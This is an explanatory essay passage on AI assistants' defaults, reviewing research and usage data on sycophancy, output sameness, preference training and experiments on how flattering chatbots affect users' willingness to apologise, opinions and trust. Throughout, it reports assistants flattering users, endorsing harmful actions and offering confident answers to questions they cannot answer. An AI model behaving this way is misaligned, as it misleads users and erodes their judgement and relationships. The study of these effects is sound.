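A user who dislikes one assistant's defaults can try another, but switching affects how much the assistant flatters them more than whether it does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's test, every company's models leaned towards the user. Cheng and colleagues found larger differences between models when people described harmful actions, so the choice of model may matter more in those cases than for ordinary advice.

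Switching between assistants may not add much variety to the answers a user gets. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were, even when the comparison accounted for the form of the answers. A single answer from a model can look original to the person who asked for it, and the similarity shows only when somebody compares answers from several models, which users of different assistants rarely do.

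*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. Individual models tended to repeat themselves, and different models often gave very similar replies. For example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

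These results suggest that competition between assistants may protect variety less than the earlier calculation implied, because that calculation gave two rivals very different preferred lengths. If rivals prefer nearly the same wording, dividing the population between them does almost nothing to preserve variety. But the tests used metaphors and unusual uses for objects, tasks with a huge range of possible answers. The gap between models and people could be smaller for an apology to Sam, because it has to mention Sam and the meeting, and people's own apologies may already be quite similar.

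### How training produces these defaults

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. The first, pre-training, is the next-word prediction described earlier. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with suitable answers. Preference training comes next and, in a common version, works like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person, or a model standing in for one, chooses the better answer.
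3. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that answers with higher predicted scores become more likely.

Nobody has to ask for flattery for this process to produce it. Suppose two answers to the apology request are equally good, except that one tells the user that anyone would have been frustrated. If raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time, the standard formula for turning choices into scores gives it an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Let p be the share of flattering answers before training and r the advantage in score. Under the usual mathematical description of preference training, the share afterwards is

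p·e^(r/β) / (p·e^(r/β) + 1 − p),

where β measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With p at 50% and β at 0.1, a common setting, the flattering answer rises to 88%. A slight lean among raters has become the assistant's usual behaviour. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result exactly, but the example shows how a default can be much stronger than the preference behind it.

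The same arithmetic applies to the other defaults. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, or prefer a complete email over a question about what the user regrets, training will favour those too. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that rewarding a model for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. Training also makes answers less varied. With the same slight advantage, an opening line that appeared in 10% of answers before training would appear in about 45% afterwards.

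People seem to prefer some flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that told them they were in the wrong. The comparison included no neutral reply, so the difference may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI flatter users more than usual, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less.

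OpenAI changed the balance of these signals when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update went out on 25 April 2025, and users soon began posting examples of the model's extravagant praise. *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report* quotes the company's announcement that it began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply at that moment. The person who sends the apology to Sam finds out only later how Sam takes it, and few people go back to change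 their rating.

OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release of a sycophantic ChatGPT update. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch specifically measured flattery. According to Roth, in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model seemed "slightly off".

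Withdrawing the update removed the sudden increase in flattery that users had complained about, but the assistant had been agreeable before the update and much of the flattery remained. In the advice test by Cheng and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, endorsed the asker in 91% of its clear replies. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, also scored 91%.

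The episode is good evidence that reward signals can increase flattery, but Yang and colleagues found that most flattery probably doesn't come from preference training. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. The table gives the averages for the three models.

| Test | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
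|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the flattery in personal matters existed before preference training. Preference training raised the flattery score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Deference on factual questions, by contrast, fell during instruction tuning. A model can therefore become better at defending a correct sum while becoming more willing to tell people that they behaved well.

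Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each set of training data activated it. For all three models, the four sets with the highest scores came from instruction tuning. This suggests that instruction tuning contributes to flattery, but a high score doesn't prove that a set made the model flatter anyone. Pre-training may contribute too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early research by Perez and colleagues in which larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

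Preference training can't be ruled out entirely as a cause, because developers often use existing assistants to write the examples for instruction tuning. Tülu 3's examples include answers from GPT-4 models, which had already been through preference training. Human raters' preference for agreement could have reached Tülu 3 through these examples, even if they look like ordinary good answers. The three models are also small, and companies such as OpenAI don't release copies of their models from each training stage, so outsiders can't repeat the test on ChatGPT.

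If the pattern holds for larger models, flattery depends on which examples a company chooses as well as on what users and raters like. Anthropic's work on relationship advice fits this view, because the company credits the improvement in Opus 4.7 to new training conversations it wrote for situations where Claude had tended to flatter.

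## Usage records and surveys: who keeps the defaults and what users notice

The tests described so far used requests that researchers wrote, so they can't show how often real users ask an assistant to behave differently. Companies' usage records can show this, but only a small part of them is public. The most informative figures are on which model people use in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the default model in August 2025 and reversed the change for most users four months later.

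### Choosing a model

A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, which makes it slower but usually better at hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted one had to select it from a menu. GPT-5 then became the default for all logged-in users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as "a single auto-switching system", which sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. Paying users could still choose a model themselves.

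Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison concluded from these figures that few people had ever used the menu.

Altman compares usage before and after the default changed, but other things changed too. People were curious to try GPT-5 because it was new, and OpenAI changed its usage limits. Some people also ignored the model menu for reasons other than accepting the default. Many had no hard question that day, and The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that most users don't know that models with different abilities exist. Even so, a rise of at least sevenfold among free users is hard to explain by curiosity alone, since few of them had sought out earlier reasoning models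 when those were new.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching models for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the company's explanation that the change was meant "to maximize choice", but points out that it also saved money if most people didn't bother to switch.

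OpenAI also told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. A source cited by The Decoder said automatic switching had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. If the source is right, some people who disliked the new default used ChatGPT less instead of looking for a setting, and a study that counted only changed settings would miss them.

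Free users have had to ask for reasoning ever since. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna their default model, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider that sets how much thought goes into each answer. On 14 September, they too lost automatic switching, except where ChatGPT switches for safety reasons, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In October, OpenAI began moving free users to GPT-6 Luna.

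The share of free users who use reasoning now that they have to press a button would be a good test of the default's effect, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have released it. A fall back below 1% would suggest that the default caused nearly all of the earlier rise. If the share stayed near 7%, the better model, or what people learned during those four months, would explain more of the rise.

Users also influence the default. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of its reasoning model because it had observed that people preferred faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

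### Who changes the settings

Model choice has little to do with flattery or finished emails, but other settings are more relevant. ChatGPT users can save custom instructions, such as a request for short answers or blunt criticism, which apply to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, every plan includes the feature, but the page doesn't give the number of people who use it. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for use of ChatGPT's study mode either.

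Usage figures for personality settings are rare, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes one incidentally. It investigates why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and traces the habit largely to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and two-thirds of those that mentioned goblins. In early 2026 users had seven personalities to choose from, according to 9to5Mac, a site that covers Apple products. If all seven had been as popular as Nerdy, more than four-fifths of responses would still have come from people who had chosen none of them. This estimate is rough because OpenAI hasn't published the other shares, and a count of responses gives heavy users more weight.

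During training, OpenAI rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures only under the Nerdy personality, which produced one in forty responses. The metaphors became more common without that personality at nearly the same relative rate, so the setting also changed the default for everyone else.

The best evidence on how people direct an assistant comes from conversations with Claude. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used automatic classifiers to analyse 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 30% of them, the user told Claude how to interact with them, for example by asking it to challenge wrong assumptions. The rate among all assistant users is probably lower, because the sample covered only conversations with several exchanges and Anthropic thinks it leaned towards early adopters. However, the classifiers may have missed people who had saved such a request in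 their settings and didn't repeat it.

Users who leave the assistant's manner alone may still ask it to change what it writes. In 86% of the conversations, users built on or refined earlier replies, although this share was bound to be high because the sample had no one-question chats. In the apology to Sam, a user who sees four paragraphs might well ask for something shorter. They are less likely to undo the flattery, because they have already read that anyone would have been frustrated.

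Anthropic found that users scrutinised Claude's work less when it produced a finished item, such as a document or a piece of code. They were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format than in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Polished work may look as if it needs no checking. Users may also have checked it outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, which the records would not include.

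People do override some defaults in large numbers. ChatGPT's Health feature can use medical information that a user has connected to it. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT can use this information without asking each time, explaining that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. A request for permission interrupts people and presumably reminds them that they have a choice. This may partly explain why they change that setting but leave flattery, which does neither, at its default.

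### The protest over GPT-4o

Some users notice a changed default at once and object to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o. It had reversed an update to GPT-4o that April because of flattery. Frequent users complained that the new model had less personality and, according to Gizmodo, called it "lobotomized". OpenAI soon gave Plus and Pro subscribers access to GPT-4o again. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, it said these subscribers had wanted it back because they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

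OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users, the number would be nearer 900,000. Some users were deeply attached to the model. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but that "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

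The 0.1% figure understates how common resistance was, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. A compilation by the marketing firm Thrive Agency (2026) lists more than 50 million paying subscribers in early 2026, or roughly one user in 18. On those numbers, a little under 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. The share may have been higher in August, before OpenAI made its newer models warmer.

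Those newer models suggest how much a vocal minority can influence an assistant's defaults. OpenAI credits the protest with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and in January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. People who had never complained, or never noticed that GPT-4o was gone, also got the warmer default.

The protesters were reacting to a sudden loss. OpenAI has since made some changes less abrupt for paying customers. When it gave all users a new default model in May 2026, it let paid users keep the previous one for three months, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports. The model the protesters wanted back was also known for its agreeableness, so their example gives little reason to expect that users will organise against flattery, particularly if it increases slowly.

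### Who is exposed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, is the fullest public account of ChatGPT's users and draws on 1.5 million conversations. It estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had expected young people to be heavier users but was surprised by the scale.

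OpenAI has since published regular updates under the name Signals. Thrive Agency's table of the data for March 2026 gives these shares of messages from users who had stated their age:

| Age | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | 30.3% |
| 25–34 | 35.8% |
| 35–44 | 18.6% |
| 45–54 | 9.1% |
| 55–64 | 3.7% |
| 65 and over | 2.4% |

People under 35 sent about two-thirds of the messages. The youngest group's share fell from 36.1% in April 2025 to 30.3%, so use is spreading to older people. The 46% in the earlier study covers a slightly wider age band and a longer period, so not all of the gap between it and 30.3% should be read as a decline. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

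The balance between the sexes in ChatGPT use has reversed. OpenAI doesn't record users' sex, so its researchers infer it from first names and leave out names that could be either. In early 2023, about 80% of weekly users had typically male names. By March 2026, people with typically female names were sending 53.5% of the messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil and Poland among the countries where female names are most clearly ahead, and Pakistan and Mali among those where male names dominate.

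Use per person is still highest in the countries that adopted ChatGPT early, but since 2023 the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in poorer countries. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Sourati and colleagues worry that models reproduce the most common patterns of English-speaking, well-off populations, and this concern applies to the many users outside those populations.

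After six months, users in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and they had tried twice as many kinds of task. Habits form through this kind of repetition, but a count of messages can't show whether people now open the app without thinking about it.

OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting work such as text or code, and "expressing" means sharing a view or feeling without wanting anything in return. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that nearly half of messages in the 2025 study were asking and 40% were doing. In OpenAI's August 2026 data, doing is more than twice as common at work as elsewhere.

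The 40% classed as "doing" is not the share of work that people outsource. A student who types "What is the answer to question 4?" is counted under "asking" but may be handing over the whole exercise. "Doing" also includes requests that outsource very little, such as a novelist's request to check the commas in a finished chapter.

In the 2025 study, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, the subjects on which flattery has worried researchers most. ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day, so that share comes to nearly 50 million a day. It might not include a request to write the apology to Sam, which could count as writing.

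According to *OpenAI Signals*, OpenAI's (2026) report on the project, these records exclude users who say they are under 18, anyone who has opted out of having their chats used for training, and accounts provided by companies and universities. The exclusion of under-18s matters because children have the most skills still to learn.

### What people notice in themselves and others

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly whether AI has changed them. The largest such survey is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude about their hopes and fears, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

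About 17% of interviewees raised what Anthropic calls cognitive atrophy, meaning lost skills, passivity or weaker critical thinking from relying too much on AI. Just under half of them, or 8% of all interviewees, had seen it first-hand in themselves or others, and the rest expected it. One heavy user in the United States said, "I don't think as much as I used to." Among teachers, 24% had seen it, compared with 19% of academics, 16% of students and 4% of tradespeople. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to have seen it, presumably in their students.

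The teachers' reports deserve more weight than most. Teachers see many students attempt similar work each year and can compare them with earlier classes, while people judging their own minds have no such comparison. But teachers know that students use AI, and may blame it for a decline that has other causes. They also see students in a setting where the temptation to take shortcuts is strongest. Anthropic suggests this may explain why tradespeople, who more often learn because they want to, reported large benefits and little atrophy.

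Far more people in the same interviews reported benefits to learning, with 30% having experienced them. The order of the questions may have encouraged this, because the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. The participants were also active Claude users, so people who had given up on AI because it made them lazy were unlikely to be included. With eighty thousand answers, chance errors are tiny, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer.

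The interviews also suggest that people notice some problems with AI more easily than others. Of those who complained that AI was unreliable, 79% had experienced the problem themselves, compared with 46% of those who worried about atrophy. Nearly half of all lawyers said they had received unreliable answers. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts asked, "Am I losing my ability to read by myself?" That is harder to check than a false citation, which a lawyer can look up, because people have to judge their own reading with the same abilities that may have declined.

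Gradual changes are even harder for users to report. In the earlier example, the assistant's influence lengthened the average email from 80 words to 86. Few people would notice that in their own writing, and someone who did could easily attribute it to a new job or a wordier boss.

A more representative survey shows that worry can be a poor guide to reliance. For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, with quotas and weights to match the population. About 56% worried about "cognitive dependency", in which people can no longer think for themselves. About a fifth of these people expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who were not worried.

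These figures mean that about a quarter of Americans expected significant disruption, and that more than half of that quarter were not worried about dependency. Worry was also less common among people who used AI at work every day (46%) than among people who never did (62%). Anthropic concludes that dependency is so far mostly a fear about the future. But people would give the same answers if those who worried avoided AI, or if those who relied on it had stopped seeing a problem. Disruption is also a poor measure of lost skill, because an accountant would be badly disrupted without a spreadsheet but might still add up perfectly well.

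Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, which will show whether worry is rising or falling. To find out whether people's skills are changing, researchers have to test them without the assistant.

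## Experiments on flattery, deference and long answers

When an AI assistant tells a user that anyone would have been frustrated, the user may see less reason to apologise. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In each one, they randomly assigned participants to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of the participants' actions.

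### Flattery after a quarrel

Two of the experiments used written scenarios. Cheng and colleagues adapted four quarrels from Reddit in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer, without knowing the readers' verdict, and read a single reply. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

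In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The flattering AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did. The table shows the average difference between people who got flattering replies and people who got disapproving ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
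| Scenarios, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Scenarios, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live-chat figures imply that flattered participants rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right, compared with 4.2 for the others. Their willingness to make amends was about 4.4, compared with 4.9. On average, flattered participants were still fairly willing to apologise, but less so than the others.

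The differences were smaller for real quarrels than for invented ones, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. They were also less clearly harmful, because Reddit readers had blamed the writers in the scenarios, but no outsider judged the real quarrels. Some participants may have been justified in feeling more in the right.

The messages that people wrote in the scenario experiments come closest to actual behaviour. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The analysis was exploratory, and the person they were writing to was imaginary, so they could apologise without real consequences.

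Two possible remedies, using a machine-like tone instead of a warm one and telling participants that an AI had written the reply, made no significant difference to either rating. Participants trusted a reply less and thought it worse when they believed an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. People who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A reader who is told that their frustration was natural, but not how the meeting looked to Sam, could easily mistake the reply for a balanced verdict.

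Flattered participants rated the AI 6% to 9% higher on measures of trust and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. The experiment did not measure whether they returned.

### Flattery compared with what?

All these differences are between an AI that endorsed people and one that disapproved of them, so they can't show which of the two affected people. If participants in the live chat would have rated themselves 4.2 for being in the right without talking to anyone, flattery accounts for the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, flattery did nothing and the criticism lowered their ratings.

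Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

A later study by a team that includes Cheng did use a neutral AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a flattering AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one, and they were no less able to see the other side. This suggests that criticism caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments. However, the study measured blame and perspective-taking instead of willingness to apologise, so it isn't a direct repeat. Participants may also have taken neutrality as approval again.

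On either reading, people change their minds because of an objection, and in the advice tests described earlier, assistants objected far less often than people did. The default may therefore harm users more by leaving out objections than by including praise.

Hall and Hart published an experiment on chatbots in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post on the study, explains that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that was troubling them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One agreed with them, one challenged them, and the third was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. People liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot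 had much the same effects as the agreeing one on liking, enjoyment and effort.

With only about 146 people per chatbot, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Liking and effort are also different from feeling in the right, so the result is weak evidence that the ordinary chatbot made anyone less willing to apologise. Still, it fits with how Ibrahim and colleagues built their neutral AI. Replies written without any instruction to agree could still contain approving language, so the team had to run the replies through the model a second time to remove it.

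*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. An unmodified GPT model reduced their chances of finding the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses found the rule five times as often.

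In July, *Science* published a letter criticising a different comparison, the one between assistants and human advisers. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect but questions whether popular Reddit comments and expert answers represent ordinary social life. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng writes (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that less flattery could make assistants seem less empathetic and put people off using them.

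In their reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect an assistant to be impartial, and they got similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They leave open whether friends and relatives would differ from the assistants more or less than strangers do.

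The size of the harm depends a good deal on that open question. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the answer depends on what would have happened without the assistant. A user who would have complained to a loyal friend and heard the same sympathy loses little by asking an assistant. But if the friend would have said "you owe Sam an apology", the user misses a remark that might have changed the email.

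### Flattery and political opinions

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues on whether a flattering chatbot makes political opinions more extreme. In the first, participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a chat. Some talked to a chatbot that flattered them, some to one that disagreed, and some to one without special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and other political topics.

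Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Their third experiment tested two versions of the flattering chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only offered approval. One-sided facts did more than approval to make people's views extreme, while approval made the conversation more enjoyable.

Rathje's results seem to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that talking to an AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The facts people heard may explain much of the difference. The ordinary AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured the user's side but still gave many arguments against it, whereas a chatbot that keeps producing facts for one side gives the user much less to weigh. The topics also differed. People are likely to have settled views on gun control, while many will never have thought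 about a particular investment. Rathje's results are therefore better evidence of what heavy flattery can do to political opinions than of what an assistant does by default.

An experiment with 83 people also suggests that agreement mostly leaves opinions unchanged. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 33% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that reinforced it, 31% after a balanced one and 59% after one that always disagreed. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The groups had fewer than 30 people each, and a count of changed opinions misses people who came to hold the same view more firmly.

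### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. They asked those with an AI to hold twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so that uncritical support might do harm. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

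People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The flattering AI weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) compared with the neutral AI. People who used the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one (0.20 SD).

Most other outcomes did not change. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well understood by them and were no less humble about their own opinions. They also didn't rate themselves significantly higher against the average person, although a short flattering chat had inflated such ratings in Rathje's experiments. Of the four main outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues fixed in advance, only the preference for human advice changed. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome,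 so that finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

A shift of 0.20 SD is small for one person. If it applied equally to everyone and satisfaction followed a bell curve, the share of people more than 2 SD below the original average would rise from 2.28% to 3.59%. But the trial compared two AIs, one instructed to agree and the other stripped of approving language. Two assistants on the market probably differ less, so switching between them should have a smaller effect.

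In a separate experiment, the same team let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The other 45% or so preferred an AI that didn't simply agree with them. People who chose the flattering AI tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

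The flattering AI did not change how people spent their time, but taking assistants away appears to. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led experiment in which regular users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. They felt less lonely and dealt with more people in person. Most had used AI mainly for everyday work tasks, so flattery is an unlikely explanation. They may have asked colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. They also knew they had given up AI assistants, which can affect how people describe their feelings.

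### Long and fluent answers

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read an AI's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

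That experiment tests verbosity directly, but only on questions with right and wrong answers. It doesn't show whether a four-paragraph apology looks more sincere than a two-sentence one or looks like something a machine wrote.

A conversational style can also increase trust. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to conversational answers seeming tailored to the question. In the quarrel experiments, however, tone did not change how far flattery swayed people. This may be because people look for signs of a reliable source when judging a fact, but need little persuading that they behaved well.

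Assistants also tend to offer an answer even when they don't know it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how this affects users. Participants faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong.

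When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. The effects were the same whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones led people to consult and follow the AI less. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

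The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about everyday use, because an assistant is often right and following it then helps. The loss of "I don't know" is more worrying, because people may accept an answer, right or wrong, without asking whether they know enough to judge it. The experiments show this happening while the advice is available. Testing whether people become quicker to answer afterwards, with no AI to consult, would take a different experiment.

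### Giving orders to a compliant machine

An assistant doesn't object to curt orders, and it carries out most requests whether or not the user says please. The worry is that people who get used to this, especially children, will start to speak curtly to one another. There is far less evidence on this than on flattery.

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker et al., 2021) studied 22 children aged 5 to 10. An animated character sometimes spoke very slowly, and the children learned to speed it up by saying "bungo". When a parent later spoke slowly, many of the children said "bungo" to the parent too, often as a joke. Few said it to a researcher they hardly knew.

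A way of speaking can therefore carry over quickly from a machine to a person. But the children seem to have judged where it would be welcome, much as the filmgoers' popcorn habit stayed in the cinema. Using an invented word in fun is also very different from being rude. The study can't show whether years of giving orders to a voice assistant would make a child more demanding at school, and it is even weaker evidence about adults, whose manners are longer established and probably harder to change.

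A better test would randomly assign families either an assistant that responds only to polite requests or one that obeys any order. After several months, researchers could record how the children ask a brother or sister for something. No device should be in the room, because a child who says please to a machine may only have learned how to operate it.

This research doesn't cover another effect of deference. The assistant that included "sorry if Sam took offence" without comment gave the user no practice in hearing an objection and answering it. The quarrel experiments are more relevant to this effect, but they varied whether the AI approved of what people had done, not whether it carried out a bad instruction.

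### What one conversation can show about a habit

Most of these experiments consisted of a single session. In Cheng's, people who used a flattering AI were less willing to repair the relationship after a quarrel than people who had been criticized, and they wanted to use the flattering AI again. This response and the reward of flattery could start a habit, but the questionnaire measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, and only for the quarrel just discussed. To show a habit, researchers would have to find a change in how people handle a later quarrel that they never mentioned to an AI.

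According to the title of Cheng's paper, flattery "promotes dependence", which in the experiments meant greater trust and a stronger intention to return. Clinicians apply a much stricter standard, which no one could meet in eight turns of chat. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, summarises a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by Impram, Szabo and colleagues, who reserve "problematic use" for people who lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or carry on despite real harm.

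The three-week trial gives a first look at repeated use. Over its twelve sessions, people felt increasingly well understood by the flattering AI, which made returning more rewarding, but they did not become more certain that they were right. Three weeks may be too short to show the full effect, since some of the health habits mentioned earlier took months to level off.

A single conversation can matter even if no habit forms, when it comes before a decision that is hard to undo. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 449 had used it for mental health support or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on the AI's advice. The survey doesn't show how many would have made the same decision anyway.

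## Experiments on having the work done by the assistant

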